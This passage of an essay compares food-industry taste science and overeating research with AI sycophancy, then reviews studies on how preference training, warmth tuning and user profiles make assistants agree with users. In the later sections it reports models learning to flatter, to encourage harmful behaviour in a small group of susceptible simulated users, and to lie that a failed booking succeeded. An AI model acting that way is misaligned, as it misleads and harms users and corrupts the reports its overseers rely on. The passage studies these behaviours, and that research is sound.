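The last term means that each flavor adds less the more there is of the other. With no vanilla, the best amount of cherry is 1.5 units, which scores 5.25. Vanilla without cherry gives the same result. A developer who tuned each flavor separately would use 1.5 units of both and still score 5.25. Tuning them together gives one unit of each, which scores 6, and the developer can find that recipe from the curve even if nobody has tasted it.

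Moskowitz used this approach when Cadbury Schweppes wanted a cherry and vanilla version of Dr Pepper. The journalist Michael Moss described the project in the *New York Times Magazine* (Moss (2013), *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*). According to Moss, Moskowitz's team prepared 31 regular and 30 diet formulas to balance the cherry, vanilla and basic Dr Pepper syrup, then ran 3,904 tastings in four cities. That is an average of 64 per formula.

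Moskowitz told Retro Report that Prego pasta sauce eventually came in 37 versions because people have different bliss points. If half of tasters like a thin sauce and half like a chunky one, a sauce in between may get the best average score even though nobody loves it. Prego avoided this problem by selling different versions, but an AI company that trains a single reward model on everybody's votes could end up with answers that nobody loves.

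Small changes to a product can also add up to a large one over a decade. Moskowitz told CNN that each generation of food marketers wants higher acceptance, and that adding a little sugar is often the easiest way to get it.

### Flavors that people don't tire of

People do not always eat the most of the recipe they like best. Moskowitz noticed this while working on Army rations in the early 1970s. Moss reports that soldiers liked flavorful dishes such as turkey tetrazzini at first but quickly got tired of them, while they could eat lots of white bread even though it never excited them. The explanation is sensory-specific satiety, the drop in pleasure from a particular food as a person eats it. This drop is fastest for foods with strong, distinctive flavors.

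Firms learned to design around this limit. Moss attributes the success of Coca-Cola and Doritos to complex formulas that excite the taste buds without a single dominant flavor. Firms also add variety within a product, such as yogurt puffs in raisin bran. Gail Civille, who runs a sensory consulting firm, told CNN that without variety in texture and flavor, people become full or "burnt out".

A firm therefore has to choose between making the first bite taste best and getting people to eat the most. Forde and de Graaf (2022), in *Influence of Sensory Properties in Moderating Eating Behaviors and Food Intake*, describe an experiment in which people liked a very sweet yogurt more than a less sweet one but ate less of it. In a field study, US soldiers ate more of the foods they liked more, but the effect leveled off once they rated a food above 5 or 6 on a nine-point liking scale. Most calories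 come from staples and savory, fatty foods, while treats such as ice cream supply only about 5%. Both researchers sit on advisory boards with ties to the food industry, though their point is inconvenient for companies that sell food on its taste.

Food companies measured success by volume. According to Moss, executives of the largest ones competed for "stomach share", the portion of people's digestive space that each brand could win. This measure is closer to engagement than to a thumbs-up rating from users.

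### What counts as hyper-palatable

Critics often describe modern processed foods as hyper-palatable, meaning so rewarding that people find it hard to stop eating them. Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, defined the term with thresholds that anyone can check against a nutrition label. *The Nutrition Facts of Comfort Foods in the United States* sets out three combinations of thresholds, and a food that meets any one of them counts as hyper-palatable.

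| Combination | Thresholds | Typical foods |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat, and at least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat, and more than 20% from sugar | Cake, ice cream |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate, and at least 0.20% sodium by weight | Crackers |

The thresholds are clear, but they don't match the everyday meaning of "hyper-palatable" well. Ordinary white bread can easily qualify, even though Moskowitz's soldiers found it dull. Sugary soda does not, because it contains no fat and hardly any sodium. *Nutrients or processing?*, a study of 2,665 items from a British diet survey, classed 46.8% of them as hyper-palatable. It would be surprising if nearly half of the items were unusually hard to stop eating.

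Fazzino also did not derive the thresholds from tests of how much pleasure each food gives. *Hyper-palatable foods in elementary school lunches* describes them as levels "hypothesized to induce hyper-palatability" and cites evidence that people tend to choose foods that meet them, but choosing a food is different from eating too much of it.

### The foods that tobacco companies sold

From the 1980s, tobacco companies owned some of the largest American food firms. Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023) asked in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* whether these companies sold more hyper-palatable food than others did. They used industry documents to identify tobacco-owned brands, then compared 105 foods from those brands with 587 other foods in government nutrition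 data from 1988 to 2001.

Tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely than other companies' foods to meet the fat and sodium thresholds, and 80% more likely to meet the carbohydrate and sodium thresholds. These are relative differences, so if 10% of other companies' foods met the carbohydrate and sodium thresholds, 18% of tobacco-owned foods would.

The comparison alone can't show that tobacco companies made the recipes worse, since they may have bought firms that already specialized in salty snacks and meats. Company records give some evidence that tobacco companies applied their methods to food. Laura Schmidt, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, studied how Philip Morris developed Lunchables, the boxed lunches for children. According to Michigan Public's *Big Tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (2026), she found that the company took flavor technology that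 had made low-nicotine cigarettes more palatable and used it on lower-fat cheese and processed meat. The records are good evidence of how the company worked, but they don't show how much more people ate as a result.

By 2018, more than 57% of foods met the fat and sodium thresholds whether or not a tobacco company had ever owned the brand. Competitors may have copied what sold, as critics of AI companies fear will happen with flattery. Firms might also have arrived at similar products independently because buyers liked them.

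### What happened when people could eat as much as they wanted

The best evidence on overeating concerns ultra-processed food, which the Nova classification defines as industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives rarely used in home cooking. Many of these foods are also hyper-palatable by Fazzino's thresholds, but the two categories are not the same.

In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (2019), Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues had ten men and ten women live in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered each person twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. Both diets offered meals with about the same calories, sugar, fat, salt and fiber.

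People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained an average of 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the first and lost the same amount on the second. Yet their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only about 5 points out of 100, which could easily have been chance. A trial of 20 people can't rule out a somewhat larger difference, but if taste were the main cause of such a big rise in eating, the difference in ratings should have been easier to detect.

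People also ate the ultra-processed food faster, perhaps because it was softer. Excluding drinks, it had about 85% more calories per gram. (The researchers had matched the diets on overall calorie density by dissolving fiber in beverages, which do little to fill people up.) Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the same meals in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*. They found that the average ultra-processed meal people ate weighed 424 grams and supplied 830 calories, while the average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and supplied 719. A lot of the food people ate on the unprocessed diet was fruit and vegetables.

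Kevin Hall, who led the trial, then designed a second one to separate calorie density from hyper-palatability. Participants got four diets for a week each. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results from 18 people, half the number planned. Intake was about 1,000 calories a day higher on the richest diet than on the minimally processed one. Hall also reported three smaller gaps, which add up to 1,000 if they are the steps from each diet to the next:

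| Diet | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks | Extra calories eaten a day, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 55% | 1.01 | About 170 |
| Ultra-processed, dense | 56% | 1.90 | About 630 |
| Ultra-processed, dense and hyper-palatable | 74% | 1.95 | About 200 |

On this reading, calorie density had by far the largest effect, and the other two steps were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle read the figures differently in *Ultra-processed foods and calories* (2024), taking 630 calories as the gap between the richest diet and the ultra-processed diet low in both calorie density and hyper-palatability. Density would then account for about 430 calories, still twice the effect of hyper-palatability. Participants again rated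 the meals about equally pleasant.

The trial was a weak test of hyper-palatability in one respect, because even the diets "low" in hyper-palatable food got more than half their calories from it. It also had no diet that was hyper-palatable but low in density, so it can't show whether the extra 200 calories depend on combining hyper-palatability with high density.

### Texture, and diets that did less harm

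Eating speed can affect how many calories people eat, even when the food is equally processed and equally well liked. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 Dutch adults two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat slowly and one with textures that they eat quickly. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet. That diet also contained less fat, but in their analysis the researchers did not attribute the result to this difference.

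People ate less on the slow diet but weighed about the same after it as after the fast one. They lost 0.43 kilograms of body fat on the slow diet, so a longer trial might well have found a difference in weight. Hall's second trial found no clear differences in eating speed between diets with very different intakes, so texture is probably one of several causes of overeating.

Ultra-processed diets don't always lead to weight gain either. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, researchers gave 55 adults in England two eight-week diets that followed official healthy-eating advice. People lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes another trial, in which 43 young men living at home ate about the same number of calories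 on both diets, though nobody checked objectively whether they stuck to the food provided.

These trials lasted weeks, but the diseases that critics worry about take years to develop. *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction* (LaFata, Allison and colleagues, 2024) cites four studies that followed thousands of people for an average of 6.6 to 19 years. Those who ate the most ultra-processed food had a 25% to 62% higher risk of death than those who ate the least. People who eat a lot of it also tend to differ from others in income and habits, so some of that gap may have other causes.

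### The case for food addiction

Some researchers think pleasantness ratings miss the problem, because people can crave things they don't especially enjoy. LaFata and colleagues report that people who seem addicted to ultra-processed food have stronger reward responses in the brain when they anticipate it, but weaker ones when they eat it. If so, a food could make people eat more without scoring higher in a taste test.

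The usual measure of food addiction is the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. A person qualifies with at least two of 11 symptoms, such as cravings or repeated failure to cut down, if their eating also causes serious distress or problems in daily life. Reviews covering 281 studies estimate that about 14% of adults qualify, similar to the rate for alcohol addiction. But using the scale means assuming that food can act like a drug, so a high score can't prove that it does. Food addiction is not a recognized diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses.

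Skeptics say that nobody has identified an addictive ingredient. Some prefer the term "eating addiction", which locates the problem in the behavior. Lustig (2025), who openly believes in food addiction, points out in *The battle over "food addiction"* that replacing "food" with "eating" shifts the blame from the manufacturer to the customer.

Withdrawal is another point of dispute. People who cut down on ultra-processed food report headaches and irritability that peak after two to five days, much as smokers do, but all the human studies that LaFata and colleagues reviewed relied on people's memories. Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy*, reply that addiction doesn't require it. The US Surgeon General called cigarettes addictive in 1988 without demanding evidence of marked withdrawal. In their view, compulsive use, craving and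 continued use despite harm matter more. (Ashley Gearhardt, who led the development of the Yale scale, has advised law firms on ultra-processed food.)

Their opponents cite Hall's first trial as evidence against withdrawal. Gearhardt and colleagues reply that it enrolled ordinary volunteers, not people with addictive eating habits. That is fair, but it also means that people with no known addiction ate the extra 508 calories. Ordinary people can therefore overeat without being addicted, though addiction may explain why some people can't stop.

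Moskowitz denies that his methods cause addiction, and told Retro Report that the bliss point "just makes it delicious". Moss's article was less conclusive than the article's title. Olson (2013), in *Sweet savage food marketing at the New York Times*, objected that nothing in Moss's article supported the word "addiction".

### Ludwig's case against hyper-palatability

David Ludwig, an obesity researcher at Harvard, thinks that both the addiction argument and the taste argument start from a bad definition. In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (Ludwig, 2026), a response to San Francisco's lawsuit against food companies, he calls hyper-palatability circular. Researchers label foods hyper-palatable because their nutrient mix is associated with overeating, without having to measure how good the foods taste, and then explain the overeating by saying the foods are hyper-palatable. He also asks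 why home cooking with the same nutrients wouldn't be just as addictive.

Ludwig is right that the name "hyper-palatable" implies more than the thresholds measure. But the thresholds are not circular, because researchers can feed people foods on either side of them and count the calories they eat, as Hall did. Supporters can also accept that home cooking may have the same effect. About a fifth of the hyper-palatable items in the British survey were not ultra-processed.

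His own explanation is that processing breaks down the structure of starchy and sugary foods, so people digest them faster. Blood sugar and insulin rise sharply, then blood sugar falls and hunger returns. He cites an experiment that compared a fast-digesting meal with a slower-digesting one that had the same calories, nutrients and sweetness. Four hours after the fast-digesting meal, people had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and had more activity in a brain region involved in craving. This could explain why people binge on fairly bland foods such as bread and popcorn.

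A trial in *Nature Metabolism* gives the general idea some support. An ultra-processed meal raised insulin substantially more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients (Dolan, 2026, *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*). However, people also burned slightly more calories after the ultra-processed meal, and the response to one meal is weak evidence about disease.

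Hall's results are harder for Ludwig to explain. In the first trial, people ate 508 more calories even though the diets on offer also had the same glycemic load, a measure of how much a meal's carbohydrate should raise blood sugar. In the second, calorie density seems to account for most of the increase. Fast-digesting carbohydrate may do harm of its own, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason people overate in these trials.

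Ludwig also argues that the government shares responsibility with industry. In 1988, the Surgeon General made cutting fat the top priority for changing American diets. Two years later, the government asked companies to offer at least 5,000 processed products with less fat. Companies replaced the fat with refined starch and sugar, then used additives to restore the taste and texture. A plain full-fat yogurt usually contains only cultured milk, while a nonfat one may need thickeners, flavorings and sweeteners. Philip Morris's work on lower-fat cheese is as consistent with this history as with the account of tobacco methods being applied to food. Companies still chose how to make and sell these products, but they were partly responding to official advice that wrongly judged foods by their fat content.

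### Liking, amount and harm

The food evidence separates three quantities that the comparison with assistants tends to run together: how much people like a product, how much of it they use, and how much harm it does them. The very sweet yogurt raised liking and lowered the amount eaten. The Dutch diets changed the amount without changing liking, and the insulin trial found a difference in the body's response to meals with matching calories. As a rough approximation,

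harm = amount used × harm per unit

Liking affects the amount, but so do texture, price and calorie density, and it reveals nothing about the harm per unit.

Ratings measure how much users like an assistant's answers, and messages and return visits measure how much they use it, but none of these measure the harm an answer does. One flattering reply about a cousin's restaurant could do more damage than hours of idle chat that only made someone lose sleep. A time limit would do little to prevent the harm from that reply, and more candid answers might not do much about the lost sleep.

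The toy model in which a company chooses its level of flattery doesn't distinguish liking from use, because approval stands for both. A company could remove all the flattery and still keep people chatting longer than they want, perhaps with instant replies and a question at the end of every answer, which would be more like soft texture in food than like sugar.

Huffington's description of sycophantic AI as information that tastes great but doesn't nourish relies on a doubtful account of food. In Hall's trials, people overate meals they rated about as pleasant as the alternative. Similarly, a flattering assistant could do harm even if its ratings were average, and high ratings alone wouldn't show that people use it too much.

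## Whether training on human approval produces sycophancy

Human approval may explain less of AI sycophancy than critics of AI companies assume, just as taste seems to explain less of overeating than critics of the food industry assumed. When researchers tested open models after each stage of training, they often found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training can still cause sycophancy in the way the usual account describes, in which people reward agreement and models trained on their choices learn to agree.

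### What Sharma and colleagues found in 2023

The usual account draws heavily on work by Sharma and colleagues, a team based mainly at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and sometimes dropped a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an older model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

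"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they picked. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

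The team then examined the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored sycophantic answers above plain corrections 95% of the time, but the comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the plain corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the user's error, the reward model usually scored them higher, although it still scored sycophantic answers higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

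Using this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when the researchers took the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from another model, those answers repeated mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human preferences were probably part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that later papers often named preference training as the main source of sycophancy without testing the earlier stages.

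### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training should make a model more sycophantic. They start from a model that has not yet had this training and gives each possible answer with some probability. A reward model assigns each answer a score r. Ideal training then changes the probabilities as follows:

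new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here β is how strongly training pushes toward high scores, and e^(βr) weights each answer. Z is the average weight across the original model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 every weight is 1, so the probabilities don't change. As β rises, probability shifts from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones.

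Now suppose that a user states a false claim, and count each answer as 1 if it endorses the claim and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in endorsement rate = Cov(endorsement, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance (Cov) is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. Training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when it is positive. With only two kinds of answer, the formula becomes

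change in endorsement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original endorsement rate, m₁ is the average weight of endorsing answers and m₀ is the average weight of correcting ones.

Suppose the original model endorses the claim 40% of the time, and the average weight is 1.5 for endorsing answers and 1.0 for correcting ones. The average weight across all answers is then Z = 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2, and the new endorsement rate is 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. If the weights are swapped, Z is 1.3 and the rate falls to 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31%. The same training method can therefore make the same model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

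A fairly mild rater preference is enough to raise the rate at which a model endorses a user's claim from 50% to 60%. That increase multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5. If all endorsing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, and β (the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model) is 1, endorsing answers need to score about 0.41 points higher. Under the standard reward-model formula, they would get that lead if raters chose them over correcting answers 60% of the time. But if the original model endorsed the claim only 2% of the time, the same lead would raise that to just 3%, because the model would produce very few endorsing answers for training to amplify.

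Average scores can also mislead a company about whether training will make a model more sycophantic. For example, if every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 4, corrections have the higher average score (0.5 against 0.4). At β = 1, however, endorsing answers have an average weight of about 6.4, against 1.6 for corrections, so the model becomes much more sycophantic. With very gentle training (β = 0.1), it would become slightly less sycophantic.

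A reward model trained on human comparisons gets its preference for agreement from raters who had to choose between an answer that endorsed a mistaken belief and one that corrected it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this preference is stronger when raters wrote the prompt themselves, since they may hold the mistaken belief. This is a reasonable guess, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it. It would apply to users who press thumbs-up, because they are rating answers to their own prompts.

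One study tested whether publicly available reward models favor agreement. It used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. For each question, the researchers had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's view and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with the reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that a reward model's preference predicts whether selecting for its score will increase or reduce sycophancy. The study doesn't show how often commercial reward models favor agreement, since companies rarely publish them.

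### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if corrections already have the larger weight. In the example with weights of 1.5 and 1.0, λ at β = 1 is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. This brings the average weight of endorsing answers down to 1.0, and the endorsement rate stays at 40%. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but removes none of what was there before.

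The penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues also requires a program that can tell when an answer endorses a false claim. That is feasible for trivia questions with known answers, but much harder for advice about a family quarrel. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

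### What raters chose when the user was wrong

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs, directly checked what human raters prefer. Meta makes its own assistant and has trained models on users' heart reactions, so it benefits from a finding that human feedback does little harm. However, the researchers released their code, and their results fit the modest effects Anthropic's team reported in 2023.

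The study used three datasets of human choices between answers. An AI grader judged how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
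|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers acting as the user | Real users of an open website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as for valid factual claims.

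This weakens the idea that raters simply like being agreed with, but it doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause of sycophancy. As the Meta researchers acknowledge, a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. In addition, the biggest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. That fits the guess that people who write the prompt are more biased toward agreement, though the datasets differ in many other ways. The researchers did not train models on the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

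### Preference training without human raters

Many developers now use an AI judge to score answers during training. The Meta researchers tested whether the judge's instructions could accidentally encourage sycophancy. They selected 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. An AI model then wrote scoring rules for each value and its opposite. The prompts for these rules never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting users even when the users are factually wrong.

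The researchers trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of rules. Models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test conversations, compared with 36.93% for models trained to show the opposites. A model trained under a neutral judge scored 37.89%. The gap appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. But the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it, and when they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at AI companies.

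*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. OLMo 3's preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Blank and colleagues asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

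The preference data contained no obvious sycophancy, and no human raters had chosen the preferred answers. In almost half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a much smaller one the rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model writes better. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs with the labels reversed, the rate at which it gave in fell to 0.6%. OLMo 3 had apparently picked up a difference between the two models that nobody could see in any single pair. Preference training therefore caused the increase in this case without human approval.

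### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 and two other open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks that measure whether a model abandons correct answers, echoes users' opinions or protects their self-image. After fine-tuning on example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

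Human approval may still have played a part, because AI models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. One of the benchmarks also counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophancy, so some of what it measures may be ordinary warmth.

The results also depend on how researchers apply pressure. Blank and colleagues measured a 20-point rise in OLMo 3 at the same stage where Yang and colleagues found a 3.3-point rise in abandoned answers. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, and the model already abandoned its answer about 60% of the time before preference training. A gentler test may leave more room for an increase.

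*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains some of the disagreement by separating two behaviors. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B." Models trained only to predict text already did this, and they deferred more to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. This makes sense for a text predictor, since a professor's claim is usually evidence about what comes next.

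The other behavior is giving up an answer when the user objects without offering a reason. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training abandoned them more often, including those fine-tuned only on example answers. DPO then reduced the behavior in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so its effect differs between training recipes.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked a much larger collection, 741 saved versions of 30 open models. They showed each version a moral story and a verdict it had supposedly given, then had the user disagree. Both deference and giving way were usually present before the later stages of training. In one version of OLMo 3, both rose sharply when the developers added instruction-style material partway through pretraining. Huang and Cai may have found giving way earlier than Yao and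 colleagues because they supplied the verdicts, which the models might not have chosen themselves.

Later training sometimes raised the average and sometimes lowered it. It had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on, and two models built from the same pretrained model could fail on quite different questions. A company that tests one version of its assistant therefore can't assume that the next version will fail on the same questions, even if their overall scores match.

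### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else changes when developers train models to be warmer. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

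The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. In one example, a warm model comforted a user who was feeling down and agreed with the user that the Earth was flat.

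The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply become less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

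Ibrahim and colleagues did not use ratings to train the models, so their experiment doesn't show what approval does on its own. But it makes one route from approval to sycophancy more plausible. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's model to earn more hearts, its tone became more positive, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warmer tone led to more errors. The two results come from different models and training methods, though. Companies also use more elaborate training, which might teach a model to disagree kindly.

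### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what could happen if a developer trained a model directly on users' reactions. Simulated users, played by language models, gave a small Llama model the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

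Most people probably would not reward harmful advice, so the researchers ran a version of the experiment in which only 2% of users did. Those users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The change barely showed up in standard sycophancy and toxicity tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were no different from before training. This is consistent with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which training raises or lowers sycophancy separately for each prompt. An assistant can become much worse for a few people without visibly changing the average score.

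The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's test scores. In another setting, where the chatbot's travel-booking tool failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

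The users were all simulated, and their reactions were cruder than real people's are likely to be. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group if that group rewards it for harmful behavior. It is unknown whether susceptible people actually give such behavior a thumbs-up.

### Profiles of the user

A model can also adjust to a particular person without further training. Many assistants store information about their users and add it to later conversations. The Meta researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user designed to invite undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

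The increase over the no-profile baseline fell to 2.42 points when 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated mathematics, science and coding conversation separated the profile from the message. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often stored memories affect ordinary users. The models also differed widely with no profile at all, agreeing inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. This range suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal, whatever originally causes the behavior.

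### What only the companies can check

There is strong evidence that optimizing a reward amplifies whatever preference it contains, whether for agreement or for correction. Researchers have shown in open models that AI-written preference pairs and training for warmth can increase sycophancy without human raters. The evidence that training on example answers can increase sycophancy is good but less direct, because it comes mostly from comparing models before and after that training.

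Human approval is plausibly a main cause of sycophancy in commercial assistants, but this has not been established. The best-known case is GPT-4o, where OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings before the April 2025 update that it withdrew. User approval is easy to optimize. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on hearts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten updates to Meta's assistant. They warned that a company using this reward alone would give too much weight to positive tone.

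To settle whether training on human approval makes a commercial model sycophantic, outsiders would need versions of it saved before and after each stage of training. They would also need the reward model's scores for answers that endorse false claims and for answers that correct them, the weight the company gives to user approval, and user ratings sorted by whether the user was right. Companies rarely publish any of this.

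The most useful experiment would train the same model twice, with and without user ratings, and compare how it treats people who are wrong. Han and colleagues came close when they trained with three different weights on hearts, but we can't tell from the fall in helpfulness they reported whether the model agreed more with mistaken users. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much a ban on training with thumbs-ups would reduce sycophancy. It might remove a major cause, or it might have little effect because assistants had already learned to agree from the example answers they were trained on.

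## The GPT-4o update and what AI companies measure

Outsiders can rarely see how a company's choices made its assistant more flattering. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the main exception, because OpenAI published two explanations of what went wrong and dozens of its current and former employees later talked to reporters. These accounts are good evidence that user approval helped a flattering version pass OpenAI's checks, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people.

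### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately, then combining the good ones in a single model. The April update included changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

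As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points toward flattery. The candid answer would stay ahead after any one or two of the changes, so a company that tested them one at a time would see no problem. With all three, the flattering answer would win by 0.2 points.

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), OpenAI then ran A/B tests on a handful of candidates, and the clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its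 responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

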